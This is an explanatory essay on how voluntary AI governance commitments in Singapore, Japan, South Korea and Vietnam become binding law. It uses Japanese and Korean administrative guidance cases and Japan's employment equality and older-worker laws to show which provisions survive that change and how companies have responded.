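# When voluntary AI governance commitments become law in Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam, and what survives

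## What makes a rule voluntary or binding

Between 2017 and 2024 the governments of Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam each issued principles for developing and using artificial intelligence (AI) that companies did not have to follow. Lawyers use the term soft law for principles, codes and guidelines that state what an authority expects but that nobody can enforce in court. Three of the four countries have since passed general AI statutes. When a voluntary expectation becomes a legal duty, in whole or in part, the change is called hardening. The practical question is which of the original expectations keep their content when this happens and which become weaker or disappear.

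South Korea's general statute, the AI Framework Act (also translated as the AI Basic Act), took effect on 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes it as the first fully implemented AI regime in the world to cover all sectors. Japan passed a general statute in 2025 that carries no penalties. Vietnam's general law sorts AI systems by risk and puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Singapore serves as the comparison case because it has no general AI statute, and its government has instead made individual rules binding one at a time. In October 2026 it was considering more of them, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

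### From statute to guideline

A statute on a technical subject rarely contains everything a firm needs to know to obey it. The legislature leaves thresholds, lists and procedures to the government, which sets them in an implementing decree. The decree binds firms because the statute authorises it. A ministry may then add notices with technical criteria. Below these come guidelines, which explain how officials interpret the rules but are not themselves binding.

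South Korea has all of these layers. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET, 2025), translated by a research centre at Georgetown University, defines "high-impact AI" as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights in areas such as energy supply, medical devices, hiring and lending. The government can add areas by Presidential Decree. While preparing the decree, the science ministry gave a threshold for the largest models of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's overview. A draft notice then set out which of these systems need safety measures throughout their life cycle. A draft guideline offered three ways to count the operations, using theoretical estimates, statistics or hardware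 logs, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

Each layer is easier to use than the one above it but has less authority. Engineers will mostly work from the bottom layer. A ministry can tighten or loosen a statute in practice by rewriting the layers under it, without going back to the legislature.

Guidelines can exist with no AI statute above them, and these differ in force too. Singapore's media and technology regulator has issued transparency guidelines for chatbots that the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, MDDI, describes as a "voluntary baseline". In October 2026 Singapore's central bank issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, with effect from October 2027. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) describes these as "supervisory expectations".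 The central bank also licenses and inspects the firms it was addressing, and a bank that ignores its supervisor probably has more to worry about than a chatbot company that skips a voluntary baseline. (Officials in Japan and South Korea long used a related tool, administrative guidance, in which a government body asks a firm to act in a certain way and the firm has no legal duty to obey.)

A contract can also make a voluntary text binding. The World Bank's internal policies on environmental assessment, for instance, become legally binding once the bank writes them into a loan agreement.

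### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides legalisation into three dimensions. Obligation means that a rule legally binds an actor, whose conduct can then be judged under legal rules and procedures. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that third parties such as courts or agencies have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and perhaps make further rules.

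Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost nobody the authority to apply it. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation, is moderately precise but explicitly not binding.

Two combinations matter for AI law. In the first, a strong court or agency applies a vague rule. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" but barely defines the phrase, and courts have made it increasingly precise through precedent. Abbott and colleagues class this combination as very nearly full hard law. In the second, a formally binding text requires only effort. The founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund obliges members to "endeavor" to adopt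 certain economic policies, which creates a weak obligation at best. Japanese statutes often contain a similar clause, the duty to endeavour, usually with no penalty for breach.

The scheme deliberately does not measure how strict a rule is or whether anyone obeys it. Strictness is separate because a non-binding declaration and a statute can have exactly the same content. Precision is especially easy to mistake for strictness. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A sign reading "drive slowly" may slow them down more than a limit of 55 would.

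Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, adopt the three dimensions and call an arrangement soft if it is weak on at least one of them, so even a binding text can be partly soft. Many legal scholars distinguish only between binding and non-binding rules. That distinction makes it easier to date when a principle became law, but the three dimensions better describe how fully it did.

### The case for starting with soft law, and against

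The most obvious argument for soft law is speed. It is easier and cheaper to negotiate than a statute, and an agency can issue it without waiting for a legislature. The second argument is that soft law gives regulators time to learn which safeguards work. A statute passed before anyone knows may require the wrong ones, and statutes are hard to change. Singapore's government reasoned similarly in a written answer to Parliament in July 2026, which described sector guidelines as texts that "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators feedback for later policy (MDDI, 2026).

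Whether a rule is binding also affects who consents to it. Shaffer and Pollack report the view that states will accept more ambitious commitments when they do not have to worry about enforcement. Abbott and colleagues add that a soft commitment can weaken a state's later objections to a harder one. If firms behave the same way, a company that has publicly endorsed testing will find it awkward to oppose a testing law.

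A binding rule, however, brings heavier consequences for breaking a promise, which is why Shaffer and Pollack's survey of the literature associates hard law with situations where cheating is tempting and does a lot of damage. Safety testing looks like such a situation, because a developer that skips it can release its product before a more careful rival.

A second objection concerns capture, where an industry bends a rule that governs it towards its own interests. If no court or agency is responsible for interpreting a vague norm, the actors it is supposed to govern interpret it themselves, and Abbott and colleagues expect them to do so in their own favour. If a legislature later copies industry practice into a statute, it copies that interpretation as well.

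The third objection is delay. In May 2026 the member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger a move from a voluntary code to enforceable standards for Singapore's framework on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. MDDI (2026) replied that it would keep monitoring, consulting and adjusting, and named no trigger. This is only weak evidence of delay, because in its July answer the ministry pointed to a law it had already introduced against the misuse of digitally generated content of election candidates, and promised timely action wherever existing measures prove inadequate. Still, a firm reading both answers could not tell when, or whether, the framework for agents will become binding.

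Most of the literature treats soft law either as an alternative to hard law or as a step towards it. Shaffer and Pollack show that actors also use one to undermine the other. For example, a state unhappy with an existing agreement may promote a soft text to weaken it. They expect soft and hard law to reinforce each other mainly where the powerful parties agree and have little dispute over who bears the costs. Their main case is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food, in which neither side could legislate for the other. A government can legislate for companies, but an industry that expects a strict bill still has a reason to offer a voluntary code in its place.

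### The European model of risk tiers

Later AI laws take much of their structure from the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024 and sets duties according to the risk of each use of AI. Chee (2026), in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*, describes four categories. The Act bans systems with unacceptable risk, such as those that manipulate people. From late 2027, high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, will have to keep activity logs and reach a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Limited-risk systems such as chatbots have transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems such as spam filters have no specific duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside body's conformity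 assessment (a check that it meets legal requirements) under certain EU product safety laws, or if it poses a serious risk and appears on a list covering eight areas, including biometrics. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. South Korea adopted the idea of tiers and the transparency duties but has no banned practices and much lower fines, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*.

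### Seven provisions, four questions

Seven safety provisions are specific enough to follow from voluntary text to law and on into practice:

- disclosure and labelling, which means telling people that they are dealing with AI and marking what it has generated
- risk assessment before use
- human oversight, meaning that a person can supervise the system and step in
- testing
- incident reporting, usually to a public authority, when a system has caused harm or come close to it
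- safety duties for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which laws often identify by the computation that went into training them
- explanation and redress for people affected by an AI system's decisions

The same four questions apply to each rule at each stage: whom it binds, what they must do, how exactly the text specifies it, and what follows from a breach. The last two correspond roughly to precision and delegation, while obligation is relevant to all four. The first two also cover the rule's content, which Abbott and colleagues set aside, because a rule can lose content as it gains legal force.

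Rules within a single statute can differ in how binding they are. South Korean operators of high-impact AI must provide for human oversight and document their safety measures, but they need only "make efforts" to assess the impact on basic rights, as Cooley notes. The consequences of breaking a rule also differ. The Seoul law firm Shin & Kim lists a corrective order for failing to label AI output, and a fine of up to 30 million won (about 21,000 US dollars) for failing to tell users in advance that a service runs on AI. The ministry is running a grace period of at least a year. The US government's International Trade Administration reports that during this period the ministry will generally hold back investigations and fines unless serious harm occurs, such as loss of life.

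### One rule in four wordings

Suppose a country wants developers to test an AI system before release. The wordings below are invented, but each follows a common type of text.

| Wording | Whom it binds | What they must do | How exactly | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle: "AI systems should be tested before release." | Nobody; it addresses all developers | Test | Each developer decides what counts as a test | Nothing in law |
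| Guideline: "Developers should test every system for accuracy, bias and misuse, employ outside testers and publish the results." | Nobody; it addresses all developers | Test in three respects, bring in outsiders, publish | Fairly exactly | Nothing in law, perhaps some embarrassment |
| Duty to endeavour: "Developers shall endeavour to test systems before release." | All developers | Make an effort | No measure of a sufficient effort | Usually nothing |
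| Enforceable duty: "Developers of high-risk systems shall pass the tests listed in the decree and keep the results for five years." | Developers of high-risk systems | Pass the tests, keep records | The decree lists tests and pass marks | An agency can block the release and fine the developer |

When the guideline becomes a duty to endeavour, the rule becomes binding but weaker. The statute covers testing, but it leaves out the guideline's outside testers, three subjects of testing and publication of results. A developer could arguably meet the duty by running one quick check the night before release.

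The enforceable duty to test is harder to assess. It is much stronger than the old guideline because an agency with real powers can now hold developers of high-risk systems to it. But the test results are kept in a file that outsiders cannot read, and developers whose products fall outside the high-risk list have no legal duty to test. Those developers will still be encouraged to test only if the ministry keeps the old guideline alongside the statute.

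A voluntary provision can have five outcomes when a law follows. It is strengthened if the law requires at least as much as the voluntary text did, from at least the same firms, and attaches a consequence to a breach. It is kept if it survives with about the same content and force, in a statute or a continuing guideline. It is weakened if the law covers fewer firms, requires less of them or leaves more to their judgement. It is dropped if the law has no counterpart to it and the voluntary text lapses. The outcome can also be split. For example, the enforceable duty in the table strengthens testing for high-risk systems and drops it for the rest, unless the guideline stays.

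The remaining outcome is reduction to paperwork, or symbolic compliance, in which firms produce the policies, forms and offices that show obedience but do not change their conduct. Reading the legal text cannot establish whether this has happened, because firms can respond this way even to an excellent law. Shaffer and Pollack cite a distinction between compliance, where behaviour matches a rule, and effectiveness, where the rule caused the behaviour. Drivers who were already doing 50 comply with a limit of 55, but the limit did not change their speed. A developer can likewise pass every test in the decree because its systems would have passed them anyway, and the agency will record full compliance.

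## How officials steered firms without law in Japan and South Korea, 1950s to 1990s

For decades after the Second World War, Japanese and South Korean officials used administrative guidance to get companies to change their prices, output and investment, which meant asking them to. Ginsburg's *Dismantling the “Developmental State”?* cites an estimate that guidance once made up 80 per cent of what the Japanese bureaucracy did. Firms usually complied, but their refusals are more informative because they show what the requests depended on.

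### How a request works

An official starts by asking a firm to cooperate, in person or in writing, and needs very little legal basis to do so. Nakagawa (1998), in *Administrative Guidance*, explains that one statute sets up each Japanese ministry and broadly describes its field, while separate statutes give it powers to run particular programmes. Guidance only has to fall within the ministry's field. In the 1970s the posts ministry asked broadcasters to shorten their hours to save energy, and in the 1980s the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) asked carmakers to limit their exports. Nakagawa counts both as policies that officials devised without a mandate from the legislature.

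The official usually controls something else that the firm wants. A company that declines to join a "voluntary" export agreement may still be waiting months later for a factory permit. Ginsburg notes that Sumitomo Metals lost part of its coal import quota when it left a steel cartel. Officials can also offer rewards. *Privatized Regulation* (Upham 1996) describes how MITI arranged private loans for small steelmakers that agreed to cut production, and reserved orders for foreign-aid projects for suppliers that followed its conditions on price and investment.

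The firm then has to work out what it could lose by refusing. This is difficult because a national ministry deals with the same firms year after year and can ask other ministries for help, so the firm has to worry about permits it has not yet applied for. It may also gain by complying. MITI often asked an industry to restrain competition, and firms that complied benefited from the higher prices. Upham suspects that these gains explain the shortage of lawsuits better than the legal obstacles do.

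Firms still faced considerable legal obstacles. To have an official act struck down, a Japanese firm generally had to show that it was a "disposition", a formal act that settles someone's rights or duties. A request settles nobody's rights, so a court could not strike it down. *The Impotent Sword of Japanese Justice* (Dziubla, 1985) calls this doctrine a barrier to administrative litigation. The firm could sue for damages instead, because Japanese courts treat guidance as an "exercise of public power" for that purpose (Yamamoto (山本), *行政指導の違法性に関する一考察*). But it then had to prove that a request it was free to refuse had caused its loss. Even plaintiffs challenging a formal decision rarely beat the state. Ginsburg gives success rates of 1.8 per cent in 1975 and 4.4 per cent in 1990.

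### A petrol importer and a steelmaker

Upham describes the case of Taiji Sato, who owned a chain of Japanese petrol stations called Lions Oil. Anyone could legally import petrol after notifying MITI, but in practice the domestic refiners ran a cartel and nobody imported any. In December 1984 Sato notified MITI that he was bringing in 3,000 kilolitres from Singapore, which he planned to sell ten per cent below the prevailing price. The official who took the papers objected that this would undermine national policy on domestic refining. Sato replied that he had a legal right to register and would leave national policy to others.

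The tanker reached Kobe on 28 December. On 4 January, three days before customs duties were due, Sato's bank manager told him in tears that the bank could not keep financing a company that defied national policy. The Ministry of Finance had apparently issued guidance to that effect, which the bank was legally free to ignore. Sato gave in and signed a promise not to import petrol. A leading refiner bought his cargo on the condition that it was described as naphtha in the paperwork.

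(MITI officials told a different story in private, in which Sato had only ever wanted the refiners to pay him off. Upham does not settle the matter, and remarks that this sort of murkiness is part of what makes informal regulation hard to attack.)

Sato soon found new lenders and tried again. He failed, but he had come close enough to worry MITI and the refiners, who persuaded the cabinet that they needed legal powers. In 1985 parliament passed a law requiring a permit to import petrol. Only companies with their own refining capacity in Japan could get one, which effectively limited permits to the existing cartel. The law expired in 1996.

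This case of hardening is not encouraging. Officials and industry turned to a statute when the informal rule was about to fail, and the firms that had profited from that rule got a law that suited them. The rule counts as strengthened under the scheme used earlier for AI provisions, but that does not show that the public gained. The drivers who paid for the petrol presumably thought it had not.

Tokyo Steel held out for much longer. From the 1970s MITI tried to bring Japan's minimills, small plants that melt scrap in electric furnaces, into cartels and mergers with the large steelmakers. A few more gave in with each slump, and by the late 1980s only Tokyo Steel remained outside. It had no debt, so banks could not pressure it, and when MITI wanted the industry to cut capacity and raise prices, Tokyo Steel lowered its prices. The competition authority, leaders of the construction industry and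 a minority of the ruling party took its side and opposed giving MITI compulsory powers over steel, and MITI never got those powers. Sato's legal right had been equally clear, but he depended on a loan and had no powerful allies.

### Why firms complied

Scholars have long disagreed about what made guidance work. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson put the bureaucracy at the centre of Japan's postwar growth. On this view, officials were powerful and a request from MITI was in effect an order. The legal scholar John Haley argued instead that Japanese ministries had an ambitious economic mission but few formal powers to coerce anyone, so they had to negotiate and got only what firms were prepared to give.

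Michael Young, another legal scholar, focused more on disputes such as those between builders and their neighbours. He saw guidance as a way for the government to push private parties to settle with each other, while the courts kept the bargaining within limits. Upham goes further than Haley and argues that ministries often left the decision to the industry and approved whatever it decided, without negotiating at all. For example, the posts ministry would have the competitors for a broadcasting licence agree on a single applicant, and then license that applicant.

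Miwa and Ramseyer, an economist and a lawyer, are more sceptical. They think it would have been odd for Japanese voters to keep electing capitalist politicians who then hired bureaucrats to run a nearly socialist industrial policy. Ginsburg adds that if politicians had delegated the work to officials who shared their aims, the result would look much the same as rule by bureaucrats, so it is hard to tell from the record which happened.

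The refusals help a little more in judging these accounts. Johnson's account alone cannot explain how Tokyo Steel ignored MITI for thirty years, or why MITI needed a statute to stop the next petrol importer. Haley's account fits both cases. It fits Sato's first defeat less well, since he gave up something he badly wanted in return for avoiding bankruptcy, which is a bargain only in a strained sense. Young's account explains building disputes well, but it explains industrial cartels less well, because consumers bore the cost and had no part in the negotiation. Each scholar was probably right about the cases he knew best.

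In all these accounts, an official's request had little effect by itself. A firm complied because the official could hurt it in other dealings with the government, or because it benefited from complying.

### What the courts allowed

Companies also tried to use guidance as a defence. Japanese oil companies agreed to raise prices during the 1973 oil crisis, and when prosecutors charged them with running a cartel, they said MITI had directed them. In its February 1984 ruling on the price case, the Supreme Court accepted that cooperating with guidance could make an otherwise illegal agreement lawful, but only if the guidance dealt with an emergency such as the oil crisis, no statutory method was sufficient, and officials had acted appropriately. The companies still lost, because MITI had given them a price range and they had jointly fixed exact prices within it. In 1998, Nakagawa knew of no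 judgment in which this defence had succeeded.

The Supreme Court's next important ruling, on 16 July 1985, concerned a permit for an apartment block in Tokyo. Neighbours objected to the building, and officials, who had 21 days by statute to decide, held back the builder's application while they urged the two sides to talk. According to the judgment, on the Courts of Japan website, the deadline exists so that builders can arrange their finances and temporary premises. The Court nevertheless allowed officials to wait while a settlement remained possible, until the builder clearly and sincerely stated that he would no longer cooperate. They could keep waiting after that only if his refusal was so unreasonable that it offended the shared sense of social justice.

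Officials have more room to delay approval where a statute gives them discretion. In a 1982 case, a ward chief in Tokyo waited five months before letting oversized trucks use a small road to a building site, because he feared a violent clash between the builder and the neighbours. The Supreme Court found the delay lawful. Nakagawa explains that the Court read the road law broadly enough for the ward chief to consider such dangers, whereas the building law in the 1985 case allowed an inspector to consider only technical matters.

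The city of Musashino, near Tokyo, had no such discretion. National law left building standards to the central government, so the city could not make binding rules about them. Instead it issued guidance asking developers to discuss their plans with the neighbours, win their approval, and contribute money towards schools and parks by a set formula. The city did control the water supply, and a developer who ignored the guidance could end up with a building that had no running water.

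A builder called Kiharu Yamada ignored the city's guidance and went to court. On 5 December 1978, prosecutors also charged the mayor, Kihachiro Goto, under the Water Supply Act, which forbids a supplier to refuse an application without just cause. According to the appeal judgment published by the Courts of Japan, his lawyers argued that the city had never finally refused the applications, but had only sent them back for the time being so that it could continue its guidance. The argument failed, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1989. Residents also sued Goto over 1.5 million yen of city money spent on his defence lawyers, and he had to pay it back, according to a Courts of Japan record.

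The Supreme Court ruled on the contributions in a separate case on 18 February 1993. It accepted that the city wanted to protect its residents from uncontrolled development, and that the residents supported the policy. But it held that guidance "may properly seek only contributions that are voluntary", and that the city had in effect forced developers to pay by withholding water.

These rulings protect a firm that refuses openly and keeps refusing. In another water case, a city official returned an application because the building breached the building code, and the applicant then did nothing for more than a year and a half. The Supreme Court of Japan treated the official's act as only a recommendation and denied damages. Most firms are probably more like this applicant than like Yamada, who spent two decades fighting Musashino. Even after he won, academics who studied land use told Upham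 that most developers still did most of what cities asked, possibly because it was cheaper than arguing.

### Writing the limits into statute

In November 1993 Japan passed a general law on administrative procedure, with a chapter on guidance. Under Article 32 of Japanese Law Translation's *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993), officials must rely on voluntary cooperation and may not treat a firm worse for declining. Article 33 resembles the 1985 ruling. Once an applicant has made clear that it will not comply, officials may not keep pressing it in a way that obstructs its application. Under Article 34, officials who cannot use a licensing power, or do not intend to, may not force compliance by hinting that they might. Article 35 requires officials to make clear what they want, why, and who is responsible, and to put this in writing if the firm asks, unless doing so would cause "extraordinary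 administrative inconvenience".

The duty to write things down may matter more than it seems, because a threat works best when nobody can prove it was made. The current text also requires an official who mentions a licensing power to identify the legal provision behind it and explain why its conditions are met.

The chapter has large gaps, however. It does not apply to guidance by local governments, so it would not have covered Musashino, the source of the best-known cases. A 2014 amendment added a right to ask an agency to stop its guidance, but only where the guidance is based on statute and tells the firm to correct a breach of law. Sato had broken no law, so this right would not have helped. The same amendment lets anyone who knows of a breach ask the agency to act, either by formal order or by guidance based on statute. This could help outsiders, whom the older system mostly shut out.

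Ginsburg judged the early effect of the 1993 act marginal. Keidanren, the big-business association that had lobbied for it, set up a telephone hotline that received 72 complaints in the first year, but companies pursued only five. Some companies that objected did succeed. When MITI refused to let a gas company expand its sales area, the company pointed out that the refusal had no legal basis, and MITI backed down after the publicity.

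South Korea inherited Japanese administrative law from colonial rule, and until the 1980s many of its statutes were copies of Japanese ones, including the narrow rules on who could sue the government. Its officials had, if anything, more leverage than Japan's. Under Park Chung Hee, who took power in a coup in 1961, the state ran the financial system centrally and used it to promote exports and later heavy industry. A conglomerate that needed credit for a new shipyard could get it only through the state. This put it in roughly Sato's position with his bank, except that the state did not have to go through a second ministry.

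South Korea's Administrative Procedure Act followed in 1996 and covers guidance in Articles 48 to 51. Officials must use no more guidance than their purpose requires and may not impose it against the will of the person concerned. As in Japan, they may not punish a refusal and must put guidance in writing on request, with the same exception for inconvenience. Ginsburg doubts that the "no more than required" rule will restrain officials much, because they define the purpose themselves.

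The two countries differed more outside these articles. South Korea set up an administrative court, let people sue without first exhausting appeals inside the bureaucracy, and required agencies to publish draft legislation for comment. Ginsburg attributes the difference to politics. Japan's ruling party had been in office almost continuously since 1955 and had other ways to control its officials. In South Korea, no party could count on staying in power after democratisation began in 1987, so politicians had more reason to let courts and citizens watch the bureaucracy. Lawsuits against the government increased, and by 1999 the five largest conglomerates were challenging a competition authority penalty in court, which would have been hard to imagine under Park.

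### Leverage, and firms that need no licence

These cases mostly support the view that firms follow guidance whenever the agency has some other power over them. Sato gave in when his credit stopped, and Musashino's developers paid while the city controlled their water. Tokyo Steel, which needed nothing from MITI, did not follow its guidance. If so, banks in Singapore should follow the AI guidelines, since these come from their own licensing authority.

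But leverage achieves little if officials never use it. Nakagawa reports research on Japanese fire prevention, water pollution and industrial waste, where inspectors could issue binding orders and, for waste, revoke permits. They used these powers only for exceptionally serious offences. Otherwise they kept trying to persuade violators, almost indefinitely, and many violations went uncorrected. These are safety rules, so they are a closer parallel to AI testing than petrol prices are. Compliance in the industrial cases often made firms richer, while a safety measure usually costs the firm money and benefits somebody else.

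Foreign firms are a harder case, and the best evidence on them here is Sato's later attempts to import petrol. The Singapore company that had supplied his first cargo refused to sell him a second, out of concern for its profitable naphtha business with Japan. A deal in the Philippines collapsed after the Japanese government threatened to delay foreign aid. A refinery in China also pulled out, although it offered to sell him naphtha. None of these suppliers needed a Japanese licence to refine oil, but each supplier or its government apparently had something to lose in Japan. However, a foreign bank was among the lenders that gave Sato credit after his Japanese bank dropped him. Upham thinks that bullying foreign governments, companies and banks like this more than once would have done Japan too much harm.

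A foreign AI developer that sells access to its model over the internet may be in the bank's position. Japan's 2025 AI law allows the government to give such companies guidance, but a company with no Japanese licence, loan or factory has less to fear from ignoring it. The government can still use its position as a large customer, threaten legislation, or name the company in public, which does more harm if the company sells to cautious businesses. Japan relied on naming during the COVID-19 pandemic, when officials could announce which businesses had ignored a recommendation. In February 2021 parliament added binding orders backed by fines.

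## Voluntary rules that became statutes before AI, 1985 to 2025

Japanese legislators often use a duty to endeavour (*doryoku gimu*) as a stage between voluntary guidance and binding requirements. Japan's laws on women's employment and on older workers both relied on it before parliament made their main provisions binding. Singapore's government went directly from guidelines on fair employment to an enforceable Act, while its stock exchange tightened a rule on company directors in two steps. The Japanese laws are old enough that researchers have been able to measure what employers did at each stage.

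### Equal treatment for women in Japan

For nearly forty years after 1947, Japan's only labour-law rule against sex discrimination concerned pay, so no labour statute covered discrimination in hiring or promotion. Women who objected to anything other than unequal pay had to argue that their employer had acted against public policy under the Civil Code. *Equal Employment Opportunity Act, Having Passed the Quarter-Century Milestone* (Yamada, 2013) lists judgments against companies that made women resign when they married, and a 1981 Supreme Court ruling against Nissan, which retired women five years before men.

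Japan needed a broader law before it could ratify the United Nations' 1979 convention on discrimination against women, so parliament passed the Equal Employment Opportunity Law in 1985. The law banned discrimination in dismissal, retirement age, some fringe benefits and off-the-job training. Employers only had to endeavour to treat women equally in recruitment, assignment and promotion, which matter most to a career.

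The law's defenders argued that Japanese firms planned careers around long service, that women on average left sooner, and that employers needed time to adjust. Yamada objects that judging each woman by the average woman's length of service is itself discrimination, and that lawmakers were using it to justify a weak law against discrimination. The employers' national association had also warned that the law would "cause chaos in personnel management systems", according to *Why the equal employment opportunity law failed in Japan* (Mun, 2016). People at the time compared the law to a small baby that would grow big.

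Employees did not learn how much the effort duty counted in court until the 2000s. In 2002 the Tokyo District Court ruled on Nomura Securities' system of putting men on a managerial career path and women on a clerical one. It held that the system was void from 1 April 1999, when a ban replaced the effort duty, but had not broken the equal opportunity law before then. The Tokyo High Court was stricter in a 2007 case against the oil company Showa Shell. It held that an employer who made no effort at all and deliberately kept treating women unequally went against the spirit of the 1985 wording, and that judges should consider this when deciding whether to award damages. The duty therefore had some force against employers who did nothing, but an employer who had made a token effort was probably safe.

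In 1997, parliament replaced employers' duties to make an effort on recruitment, assignment and promotion with bans on discrimination against women, effective from April 1999. It also extended the ban to on-the-job training and told employers to guard against sexual harassment. The 2006 amendment protected men as well and introduced the idea of indirect discrimination, meaning a requirement that doesn't mention sex but in practice excludes mostly men or mostly women.

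A policy group had listed seven likely examples of indirect discrimination in 2004. The ordinance under the Act banned only three, including a requirement that recruits to the main career track accept transfers anywhere in the country. The ban was therefore narrower than the Act's text alone suggested. Employers could still, for example, reserve family allowances for heads of household, though a court might object on other grounds. Yamada knows of no other country that confines indirect discrimination to a closed list.

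### Two career tracks

Around the time the 1985 law took effect, many large companies divided their staff into two tracks. The managerial track offered training, higher pay and promotion, while the clerical track offered little of any of these. Both were officially open to men and women. Wakisaka (2013), in *Changes in Human Resource Management of Women after the 1985 Equal Employment Opportunity Act*, reports that 40 to 50 per cent of companies with at least 1,000 employees had such a system between 1995 and 2000. In surveys, about half of the companies that adopted one said they had done so in response to the law.

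Wakisaka gives the companies some credit for the tracks, which let women who intended to stay say so when they were hired. Companies had hesitated to train women because so many had resigned within a few years. In Wakisaka's view, the weakness of the tracks was that people change their minds. A follow-up of women who graduated in 1987 found that many had different career plans seven years later, whichever track they had joined.

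Mun, who studied more than 1,000 listed companies from 1985 to 2009 and interviewed personnel managers at 20 companies, sees the tracks as symbolic compliance. Companies placed most women on the clerical track, which made the old segregation more formal than it had been before the law. The 1997 revision was supposed to stop companies from using tracks to separate the sexes. After it, some companies with tracks renamed them or invented new ones, and argued that the tracks reflected different functions. Others got rid of the clerical track, outsourced its work and hired even fewer women. Mun calls this second response negative compliance, because a company that employs no women in a job cannot treat them unequally in it.

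If companies had used the tracks mainly to find women who would stay, the ban should have had little effect on them, and they would have had no obvious reason to respond like this. Mun's account therefore fits the later evidence better, at least for these companies. Timing also mattered, because the government was relaxing its rules on temporary workers, which made outsourcing easier. The stronger law led companies that had never adopted two tracks, and had already brought more women into their core workforce, to hire still more women.

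Some companies openly sorted employees by sex. In 2002, three years after the ban took effect, one firm replaced its separate pay scales for men and women with two tracks, then put every man on the career track and every woman on the clerical one. The only woman among its seven designers was a certified architect, while a male colleague on the career track could not produce a simple drawing by himself. In 2016 the Nagoya High Court awarded her the difference in seniority pay under the 1947 rule on wages.

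### What happened to women's jobs

Abe (2013), in *Long-Term Impacts of the Equal Employment Opportunity Act in Japan*, found that a larger share of university-educated women under 40 held regular full-time jobs after the law than before it. The overall rate rose because more graduates were staying single, and single women were more likely than married women to work full time. The rate did not rise within either group, so the overall increase does not by itself show that the law succeeded.

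That does not quite prove that the law had no effect. Better career prospects may have been one reason women married later. Abe cites research by Edwards and Sakai, who found that women choosing their education after the law were more likely to attend a four-year university and less likely to marry before 30. Still, the law did not increase the number of women who had both a family and a career. Abe mainly blames scarce childcare and long commutes, which employers could not fix through fair hiring.

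Women's pay rose relative to men's, but mainly among less-educated women over 40. Young graduates, who presumably had the most to gain from fair recruitment and promotion, saw no similar improvement. The law's effect is hard to isolate in any of these figures because Japan went through a boom, a long recession and a large increase in non-regular work (temporary, part-time and contract jobs) during the same years.

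Conditions for working women improved during the period of effort duties. Wakisaka compared surveys of female graduates from 1991 and 1995. The share of workplaces where women were not expected to resign on marriage or childbirth, and did not find it difficult to stay, rose from 37 to 56 per cent before parliament had banned anything new. Promotion moved much more slowly. Women made up 1.0 per cent of section chiefs in 1980 and 5.1 per cent in 2011, according to Yamada. By 2025 they held 11.1 per cent of managerial posts, and only 8.3 per cent at large companies, against a government target of about 30 per cent, according to The Nation's *Share of female managers in Japan still short of govt target* (2025).

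### Keeping older workers employed

Financial pressure led to Japan's law on older workers. Because the population was ageing, the government needed people to draw their pensions later. Most companies retired staff at 60, so a higher pension age would have left many people with neither a salary nor a full pension.

Japan's parliament twice required employers to make an effort and later made the rule binding. From 1986 employers had to endeavour not to set a retirement age below 60, and in 1998 setting a lower age became illegal. From 1990 they had to endeavour to keep people on after retirement age, and from 2006 they had to offer this up to the pension age. At first, companies could turn away workers who failed to meet criteria agreed with employee representatives. A 2012 amendment abolished this exemption, but companies that already used it had until 31 March 2025 to phase it out. In both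 cases, employers had at least twelve years' notice before the binding rule took effect.

Kondo and Shigeoka's *The Effects of Elderly Employment Stabilization Law on Labor Supply* measures what the 2006 obligation added. A later pension also makes people work longer, whatever their employer offers, but the pension age for men began to rise in 2001, five years before the obligation took effect. Men born from 1941 to 1945 therefore faced a later pension while employers still had only an effort duty. Men born in 1946 or later faced a later pension and were also covered by the obligation. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the obligation from that of the pension reform.

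The data came from Japan's monthly labour survey, which covers about 100,000 people. For each birth year, Kondo and Shigeoka looked at men within a year of their sixtieth birthday and estimated how much employment dropped at exactly 60. The table gives simple averages of these birth-year estimates.

| Men born | Employers' duty to keep them on at 60 | Pension age | Average drop in employment at 60 |
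|---|---|---|---|
| 1938–1940 | Endeavour | 60 | 9.3 percentage points |
| 1941–1945 | Endeavour | 61 to 63 | 9.6 percentage points |
| 1946–1950 | Binding | 63 to 65 | 5.2 percentage points |

The later pension alone made almost no difference at 60. The obligation nearly halved the drop, and the change was immediate, from 9.8 points for men born in 1945 to 5.4 for those born in 1946. The drop varied from year to year and was back at 7.9 points for men born in 1949, but in all eight birth years under the effort duty it was larger than the average under the obligation. Since all of these men turned 60 after 1990, the comparison cannot rule out that the effort duty had already helped a little before they reached 60.

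The legislature had announced the obligation in 2004, and some employers may have acted before the deadline. Compared with men born in 1942, men born in 1946 stayed in work about four months longer, and men born in 1945 about two months longer.

The law let companies end a regular contract at 60 and rehire the same person as non-regular staff, usually for much lower pay. Men born in 1946 were 8.7 percentage points more likely to be working at age 61 than men born in 1942, and most of that gain was in non-regular jobs.

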